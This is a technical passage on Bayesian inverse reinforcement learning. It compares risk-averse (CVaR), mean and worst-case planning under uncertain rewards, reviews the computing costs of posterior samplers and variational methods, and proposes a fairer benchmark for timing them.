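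For a small MDP and N sampled rewards R₁, …, R_N, a linear programme finds the policy with the best CVaR. It describes a policy by u, the expected discounted number of times the policy takes each action in each state, and maximises

σ − (1/(qN)) Σ_i max(0, σ − R_i·u)

over u and a cut-off σ, with constraints that make u achievable under the transition probabilities. For the shortcut and the worst fifth, the best cut-off is σ = 10 and the formula gives 10 − 70/2 = −25, as it should. A weight λ on the mean and 1 − λ on CVaR sets how cautious the policy is. With q = 0.1, the shortcut wins only if λ exceeds 0.984. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the method to continuous states and unknown dynamics.

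CVaR has a weakness that the mean does not share, because its choice can depend on unidentified parts of the reward even in the original environment. Suppose there is also an independent 10% chance that every route's return is lower by 100. No behaviour could reveal this change, because it favours no route. The worst tenth of the posterior now consists of exactly the cases with lowered returns, so it no longer singles out the cases where the shortcut is dangerous. Within this tenth the shortcut averages −97 and the detour −98, so CVaR selects the shortcut.

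Measuring each policy against a baseline prevents this. Brown and colleagues offer a version that subtracts the expert's return from the policy's return under the same reward. A shift common to both returns cancels, and so does potential shaping, as long as the environment and the starting state are unchanged.

### Risk aversion on random grids

In 2026, Bajgar and colleagues tested mean and risk-averse policies on the 100 random 8 × 8 grids they also used to check calibration. They rescaled returns in each grid so that, under the true reward, a random policy scores 0 and the best policy scores 100. The last two columns show each policy's results on the posterior sampled by ValueWalk.

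| Policy | True reward | Posterior average | Worst tenth of posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, mean | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, risk-averse | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| Q-based, mean | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| Q-based, risk-averse | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, mean | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, risk-averse | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |
| Truly optimal | 100 | 64.0 | −4.1 |
| Random | 0 | 5.4 | −17.1 |

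With the sampled posterior, risk aversion changed little. It raised the worst-tenth score by 2.2 and lowered the posterior average by 4.4, and the two policies' scores under the true reward differ by much less than their standard errors. With the Q-based posterior, risk aversion lowered the average return by 17 points and raised the worst-tenth score by less than one point. Bajgar and colleagues take this as a sign that the approximation is less accurate in the tails than at the mean, and a risk-averse policy depends on the tails. They also write that risk aversion lowered the mean return for all methods, but AVRIL's scores rose on every measure. AVRIL's mean policy was worse than random, so almost any change would have improved its scores.

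The truly optimal policy scores −4.1 in the worst-tenth column because that column measures performance under rewards the observer still considers possible. In most cells the posterior stays close to the prior, with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 3. The optimal policy doesn't avoid these uncertain cells, and may go to one and stay there because its true reward is high. The observer doesn't know this, and in the worst tenth of cases for that cell the reward averages −6.3 per step, or −63 in total when γ is 0.9. The policy's low score therefore reflects the observer's ignorance, and a user who ranked policies by that column would place the best one far below a cautious one.

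The mean policy's posterior average, 112, is also far above the 75 that it earned. With a correct posterior, the two values would be close over many grids, although rescaling by each grid's true rewards can make them differ. The prior is probably another cause. Bajgar and colleagues made the tenth of cells with the highest rewards terminal, so that reaching one ends the task, but the prior treated all cells alike. The observer therefore expected to find unvisited cells where it could collect a high reward forever.

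### Harmless and harmful spread

For the cleaning robot, the same spread can be harmless in one environment and harmful in another. Shaping its reward with v(dock) = −k gives rewards of 0 for waiting, 0.9k for going to the dock and 1 − 0.1k for charging. Demonstrations provide no information about k, but planning in the original environment doesn't require it.

Suppose the environment changes in one of two ways. In the first, going fails one time in ten and leaves the robot in the hall. Going is still best whenever k is above −90. In the second, someone rewires the robot so that waiting takes it to the dock and going leaves it in the hall. Going at every step is then worth 9k, and waiting is worth 0.9(10 − k), so going is better if k is above 0.91.

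| k | Wait | Go | Charge | Original | Going sometimes fails | Effects swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0 | −4.5 | 1.5 | go | go | wait |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | go | go | wait |
| 10 | 0 | 9 | 0 | go | go | go |

If the posterior for k is normal with mean 0, waiting is the best choice under the mean reward in the rewired robot. Compared with the best choice when k is known, waiting loses on average about 1 unit of return if the standard deviation is 1, and about 35 units if it is 10. In the original environment, the loss is zero for both posteriors.

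This gives a practical test of whether ambiguity matters. The user samples rewards from the posterior, plans for each one in the environment where the policy will run, and computes how much the chosen policy loses under each. If the losses are all small, the remaining spread is harmless in that environment, however wide it is. The test is no more reliable than the prior, because the prior alone determines how k varies.

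Lazzati and Metelli show that Ramachandran and Amir's uniform prior, though it looks neutral, makes some policies more probable than others before any data arrive. For an exactly optimal expert, they replace it with a prior that makes all deterministic policies equally probable. After rescaling, the mean reward in each state the expert visited is then 1 for the expert's action and 0 for any other. Under this reward, going forever is worth 10 for the rewired robot and waiting is worth 9, so the robot would repeat the action "go" and never reach the dock. Simulations on a 10 × 10 grid with reversed arrows also produced policies aimed at replaying the expert's actions. Replaying them is sensible only if the expert cared about the actions themselves rather than where they led.

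The agent's knowledge can change too, even if the dynamics do not. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) uses a game with two doors, one hiding gold worth 10 and the other a tiger worth −100. The expert knows which is which and opens the door with the gold at once. A learner without that knowledge who imitates the expert's mixture of left and right doors gets −45 on average, ignoring discounting. Listening first carries a penalty of 1 and reveals where the tiger is, for a total of 9. The expert never listens, so the demonstrations don't show the size of this penalty, and the paper supplies it through a separate prior. Listening is better than imitating as long as the expected penalty is below 55, so even a rough prior leads to the right choice, but a method that heavily penalises every unvisited state would not.

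### Planning for the worst feasible reward

A user who distrusts every prior can choose a policy without assigning probabilities to rewards. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the policy that minimises the largest loss over the feasible set, which contains the rewards compatible with the behaviour. That largest loss is also a guarantee, because the policy's loss cannot exceed it for any reward in the set. If this loss is too high for the intended use, the user knows that the data are insufficient and can collect more.

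Suppose an agent must make one final choice among three actions, and two rewards are feasible. The first reward pays 1, 0 and 0.5 for the three actions, and the second pays 0, 1 and 0.5. The third action is not the best under either reward, but it falls only 0.5 short of the best action, while each of the others can fall short by 1. A method that picks an arbitrary feasible reward and plans for it would never choose the third action. Neither would a user who gave the first reward a probability of 70%, because the first action would then have an expected return of 0.7, compared with 0.5 for the third.

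The size of the loss also matters more than whether the optimal policies agree. Suppose the feasible rewards for three actions are (1, 0, 0) and (0.9, 1, 0). The optimal actions differ, but always taking the first action loses at most 0.1. Lazzati and Metelli recommend mixing the first two actions equally in such a case. This is a mistake because the equal mixture loses 0.5 under the first reward. Taking the first action 91% of the time and the second otherwise limits the loss to about 0.09.

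In the experiment, the task was to estimate how much more a simulated person would value one driving policy than another. After six pieces of feedback, the difference could still be anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02. The robust estimate was the midpoint, 0.20, which could be wrong by at most 0.82, whereas an estimate from an arbitrary feasible reward could have been wrong by as much as 1.64. The true difference was 0.39.

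The method is only partly independent of a prior. The feasible set is unbounded, so without limits on the rewards the largest loss can be infinite for every policy. The user must set bounds, which can decide the result. For the rewired robot with k between −10 and 10, waiting can lose up to 90 and going up to 108, so the robust choice between them is to wait. Raising the lower bound to −5 reduces the largest loss from going to 58.5 and reverses the choice, without any new evidence about the robot. In this example, using the mean reward under a uniform prior on the same bounds gives the same answers, because both rules depend only on the midpoint of the range.

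Worst-case planning can also be far too cautious. Brown and colleagues mention a robot that avoids an unfamiliar patch of red floor because it might be lava, and a car that never merges onto a busy road. CVaR falls between the mean and worst-case rules. A share of 100% gives the mean policy, and a share no larger than one posterior sample gives the policy with the best return under its worst sampled reward. The worst-case rule is most useful when the user can justify the bounds on the reward but not the probabilities within them, and when a guarantee is worth losing some average return. If earlier tasks have shown which rewards are common, the rule ignores that evidence, so even the least plausible reward within the bounds can determine the policy.

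## Comparing the computing costs of the methods

A user who plans with the posterior mean, or who guards against the worst rewards in the posterior, first has to compute that posterior. The methods differ greatly in how much computation they need. On one grid with 144 states, a single independent draw took less than a second with one sampler and about four minutes with another. Most published figures are harder to compare than these two because researchers use different units and stop timing at different points.

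### Units of cost

Counting planning problems is a reasonable way to compare methods when planning takes up most of the running time, and the count doesn't depend on the computer. But some planning problems take much more work than others. According to Rawat and Rust, one pass of the Bellman equation takes on the order of |A||S|² operations, while policy iteration needs only a few rounds but takes on the order of |S|³ operations in each. With 144 states and five actions, that is about 100,000 operations per pass and 3 million per round. Reducing the initial error a thousandfold takes 66 passes, or 7 million operations, at γ = 0.9 and 688 passes, or 71 million operations, at γ = 0.99. A sampler that starts from its previous solution may need only a pass or two. The count is also zero for methods that never plan, even though they still require computation.

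Seconds per effective sample is a better unit for samplers, because it reflects both the time per step and the correlation between successive samples. However, the same chain has a different effective sample size for each quantity. In the earlier example with two reward weights and 100 measurements, a random walk needs about 200 moves to reach an independent value of the weights' sum. If it needs only five for their difference, and each move takes a millisecond, the run takes 0.2 seconds per effective sample of the sum and 0.005 seconds per effective sample of the difference. The lower figure is the relevant one for predicting behaviour in the original environment, which depends only on the difference, but behaviour in a new environment may also depend on the sum.

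Variational methods don't produce a Markov chain, so their users usually report wall-clock time to convergence. That time depends on the hardware, the implementation and the stopping rule, and a method can converge quickly to the wrong posterior.

Some methods also need simulator runs, solved training tasks or pretrained features before they can use any demonstrations. Suppose one method takes 100 hours to prepare and then a minute per expert, while another takes an hour per expert with no preparation. The first method takes less total time if there are at least 102 experts, but about 100 times as long if there is only one.

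### Three samplers on three grids

In 2024, Bajgar and colleagues timed three samplers on grids of 3 × 3, 6 × 6 and 12 × 12 cells. PolicyWalk and its gradient-based version, PolicyWalk-HMC, sample rewards, which requires planning during sampling. ValueWalk also uses gradients but samples Q-values (state values on these grids) instead, so it needs no planning. The table gives seconds per effective sample.

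| Sampler | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| PolicyWalk-HMC | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |

At 144 states, the largest size, ValueWalk was about 320 times as fast as PolicyWalk. Comparisons with PolicyWalk-HMC show that using gradients accounts for a factor of about 13 and working in Q-values for a factor of about 24. At nine states, these factors were only 1.1 and 4. Collecting 400 effective samples, the usual minimum, at 144 states would take five minutes with ValueWalk, two hours with PolicyWalk-HMC and 27 hours with PolicyWalk.

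The factor of 13 may not be due to gradients alone. PolicyWalk moves between neighbouring points on a grid of possible rewards, and its speed depends on the grid's spacing. Bajgar and colleagues also did not time a random walk over Q-values, so the share of the speedup attributed to each change could differ if the two changes were made in the other order.

ValueWalk was fastest at all three sizes and its lead grew, but three sizes are too few to establish a scaling law. If the time per effective sample grew as a fixed power of the number of states, each fourfold increase in states would multiply it by the same factor, but PolicyWalk's factors were 10 and 27. Extrapolating PolicyWalk's time to 576 states gives 43 minutes per effective sample with the first factor and nearly two hours with the second. ValueWalk's factors were 3.6 and 1.1, but its time can't stay almost flat as the number of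 states grows, because each step uses the whole table of transition probabilities. Fixed software overhead probably took up most of the time on grids this small.

The paper does not specify the method for counting effective samples or the hardware used to run the grids. The ratios between samplers are therefore more informative than the absolute times in seconds.

### Sampling against approximation

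Run times for the other methods come from a wider range of tasks and machines. The first three rows below are from the same 2024 study. The figures for Q-based variational IRL, which fits a correlated Gaussian to the Q-values, come from the 2026 study by Bajgar and colleagues. Brown and colleagues reported the figure for Bayesian REX, which learns from preferences between trajectories.

| Method | Task | Time | Hardware |
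|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | Three control tasks | 2–19 hours | RTX 3090 GPU, or a CPU with fewer demonstrations |
| AVRIL | The same control tasks | 1–5 minutes | Not stated |
| AVRIL | 3 × 3 grid | 43 seconds | Not stated |
| Q-based | Grids, Lunar Lander, driving simulator | 2–15 minutes | One CPU core |
| Q-based | Pong | About 90 minutes | V100 GPU |
| Q-based | Space Invaders | About 7 hours | V100 GPU |
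| Bayesian REX | 100,000 sampling steps | 5 minutes | Laptop |

On the control tasks, AVRIL was somewhere between 24 and 1,140 times as fast as ValueWalk. The range is wide because the study does not match the two methods' times task by task. AVRIL used a neural network with two layers of 64 units, while ValueWalk's networks had between 8 and 48 units in total. ValueWalk ran for a fixed 5,000 or 10,000 steps after a warm-up period in which it tuned its step size. Its running time therefore reflects the chosen number of steps, not the time needed to reach a given accuracy. It did not adapt to differences in scale between the network's parameters, though doing so might have made it faster. Once trained, ValueWalk took less than a millisecond per decision.

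On the small grid, however, ValueWalk could produce about 215 effective samples in the 43 seconds that AVRIL took to converge. That is enough to estimate each mean reward with a standard error of 7% of its posterior standard deviation, whereas AVRIL's posterior was about four times too narrow in some cells. Since sampling can give a better answer in the same time, there is little reason to use AVRIL's approximation on this grid.

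The same may be true of the 8 × 8 grids in the 2026 study, where the Q-based posterior was on average 0.486 units of reward away from the sampled one. If a cell's posterior is roughly Gaussian with a standard deviation of 3, a set of n independent draws from it is typically about 1.28 × 3/√n away from it. About 60 draws would therefore be as accurate as the Q-based method, and about five would be as accurate as AVRIL. At the speeds measured on the 6 × 6 and 12 × 12 grids, ValueWalk would take about 45 seconds plus warm-up to produce 60 draws, while the Q-based runs took at least two minutes.

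This is only a rough estimate, since it applies timings from one set of grids to another. Sixty draws are also too few to estimate the tails well, because only three of them would fall below the fifth percentile. The Q-based runs had a fixed length of about 20,000 iterations, so the method may have reached its final accuracy earlier. The case for variational methods is much stronger in environments that samplers cannot handle. Even there, training time depends heavily on the number of steps the user chooses. Pong and Space Invaders both ran at just under 40 training steps per second, but Space Invaders took longer because it ran for a million steps instead of 200,000.

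Bayesian REX takes three milliseconds per raw sample, far less than any of the times in the grid comparison. With the step size that Brown and colleagues used for Atari games, however, each effective sample would take about 2,500 steps, or 7.5 seconds, if the posterior were flat. Neither figure includes the time needed to train the network that supplies the features.

### Gains in iterations and in planning problems

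Some published speedups are measured in iterations rather than seconds. How and Michini reported "substantially faster convergence" than PolicyWalk's, with a roughly tenfold reduction in iterations and no loss in solution quality. Their cooling schedule narrows the posterior, so the comparison measures how soon the sampler finds a good reward. To estimate the posterior's width, a user would have to run the chain without cooling, and the tenfold gain may not carry over.

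Mandyam and colleagues criticise the use of Q-values in the likelihood partly because it makes inference computationally intensive. Their method, kernel density Bayesian IRL, avoids planning during inference but requires solving the training tasks first. For nine rewards with five possible values each, covering every combination would take about two million tasks. A PolicyWalk run of a million steps on the 3 × 3 grid solves at most about a million planning problems, many of them trivial, so PolicyWalk would need less computation for a single expert. Kernel density Bayesian IRL would need less if the training data already existed, or if the observer wanted to study thousands of experts in the same environment.

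### Solving and sampling at the same time

Economists faced the same problem with dynamic discrete choice models, where a Bayesian sampler also has to plan for each set of parameters it tries. In *Bayesian Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Imai, Jain and Ching (2009) spread the planning over the whole sampling run.

1. Propose new parameters close to the current ones.
2. Approximate the value function for the proposal by averaging value functions stored in earlier iterations, with more weight on those whose parameters were closest.
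3. Compute the likelihood from this approximation, and accept or reject the proposal.
4. Apply the Bellman equation once for the proposed parameters, and store the result.

The user has to discard the early draws because they rely on crude value functions. Later draws are more accurate because the store contains more solutions from nearby parameters. Each step depends on the whole store, so the sequence is not a Markov chain, but Imai and colleagues prove that it converges to the true posterior.

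The test used simulated firms that decide whether to enter or leave a market. Because the firms differ in profitability, the conventional approach has to solve a planning problem hundreds of times for each firm at every estimation step. The new method was about five times as fast as simulated maximum likelihood and significantly more accurate. Simulated maximum likelihood returns a single estimate rather than a posterior. A conventional Bayesian sampler would have been slower than simulated maximum likelihood, because it usually needs many more iterations than a maximum-likelihood search.

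Imai and colleagues warn that the averaging can eventually take more computation than solving the planning problem. In their example, the program kept up to 3,000 past solutions and averaged the 2,000 nearest. With those settings, comparing parameters, averaging and making one pass of the Bellman equation would take about 420,000 operations in a model with nine parameters, five actions, 144 states and γ = 0.9. A full solution by repeated passes would take about 7 million. If the model had only nine states, the same steps would take about 45,000 operations, compared with 27,000 for the full solution.

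The method also needs stored parameters close to each proposal, and these become scarce when there are many reward weights. The convergence proof requires the number of stored solutions to grow faster than h^(−9J), where h is the width of the neighbourhood used for averaging and J is the number of parameters. This condition may be much stricter than necessary in practice, but it suggests that the method is better suited to an economic model with nine parameters than to a table of 144 rewards.

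Rawat and Rust describe an older shortcut, by Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller, for rewards that are weighted sums of K features. It estimates the expert's policy directly from the data and uses that estimate to compute the expected future total of each feature. This requires solving K + 1 systems of linear equations only once, however many weight vectors the user then tries. But errors in the estimated policy, which can be large in states that the expert seldom visits, carry over into the estimated weights.

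### How comparisons become unfair

A method can look fast because the method it is compared with uses a slow solver. In 2012, Che-Lin Su and Kenneth Judd claimed that a method called MPEC was much faster than the standard algorithm for dynamic discrete choice, which solves a planning problem for every set of parameters it tries. Rawat and Rust attribute the difference to the standard algorithm's solver, which applied the Bellman equation repeatedly and is slow when γ is close to 1. With Newton's method as the solver, the two took roughly the same time, and the standard algorithm was faster on test problems with large samples. Rust devised the standard algorithm, so he is not neutral, but the explanation is easy to test by changing the solver. The choice of solver may also matter for the speed-ups of up to a thousandfold reported for a 2026 method by Oğuz and Bray, and for the running time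 of any version of PolicyWalk that solves each planning problem from scratch.

Access to the transition probabilities can also distort a comparison. The original AVRIL trains only on recorded steps, perhaps 50 of them. The improved version, which Bajgar and colleagues gave the transition probabilities, checks every state-action pair, or 720 pairs on a 144-state grid with five actions. Quoting the original's run time alongside the improved version's accuracy would mix results from two different methods. The 2024 study left out kernel density Bayesian IRL because it depends on access to the transition probabilities.

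The time spent on tuning is also easy to overlook. In the 2026 study, Bajgar and colleagues chose AVRIL's λ by comparing its results with ValueWalk's on ten separate grids. At about 0.7 seconds per effective sample, ValueWalk takes about an hour to draw 5,000 nearly independent samples, so the reference runs for tuning would take about ten hours. AVRIL itself runs in minutes, but a user who tuned it this way could have spent those ten hours sampling ten posteriors with ValueWalk instead.

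Some methods also require computation after inference. Rules for choosing the next demonstration often require uncertainty estimates for Q-values, which AVRIL does not provide. To use AVRIL with such a rule, Bajgar and colleagues sampled rewards from its posterior and solved a planning problem for each one, which they describe as very computationally demanding. ValueWalk and the Q-based method include Q-values in their output.

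### A fair test

A fairer measure would be the time a method takes to come within a stated error of a long reference run. The 2026 study has much of what this test needs: 100 random grids, the same demonstrations and prior for every method, and 5,000 reference samples per grid. However, it reports accuracy and run time separately.

1. Give every method the same demonstrations, prior, rationality coefficient and transition probabilities, in environments of at least four or five sizes.
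2. Run the reference sampler from several distant starting points until it has thousands of effective samples in every direction, including the unidentified ones. On the smallest environment, check it against a second sampler.
3. Fix the permitted error in advance. For example, a method's 90% intervals should contain between 87% and 93% of the reference samples, for individual rewards, for differences between rewards and for the expert's action probabilities.
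4. Run every method on the same machine and save its posterior at regular intervals. Record when its error falls below the limit and stays there, counting warm-up and tuning.
5. Report preparation time separately, with the number of experts needed to make it worthwhile.

The third step uses reference samples because a method could pass a test against true rewards by returning the prior, which takes no computation. Where the demonstrations have halved the standard deviation without moving the mean, the prior's 90% intervals contain 99.9% of the reference samples, so a method that returns the prior fails. Differences between rewards need a separate check because intervals for individual rewards don't test correlations. With 5,000 independent reference samples, the sampling error in each percentage is only about 0.4 points.

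Some methods will never reach the limit, and researchers should report that instead of a time. On the 8 × 8 grids, the Q-based method would meet a limit of 0.5 on the distance from the reference posterior but AVRIL would not, and neither would meet a limit of 0.3. A sampler can meet either limit if it runs for long enough, although halving its error takes four times as many samples. The choice of limit can change which method ranks first, so researchers should publish the whole curve of error against time.

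A reference run is not feasible for a problem as large as Space Invaders. Simulation-based calibration needs no reference, but it requires a new fit for each simulated expert. At seven hours per fit, a hundred experts would take 700 hours on the same GPU, compared with seven hours to compute the original posterior. That total excludes the time needed to train the experts on rewards drawn from the prior.
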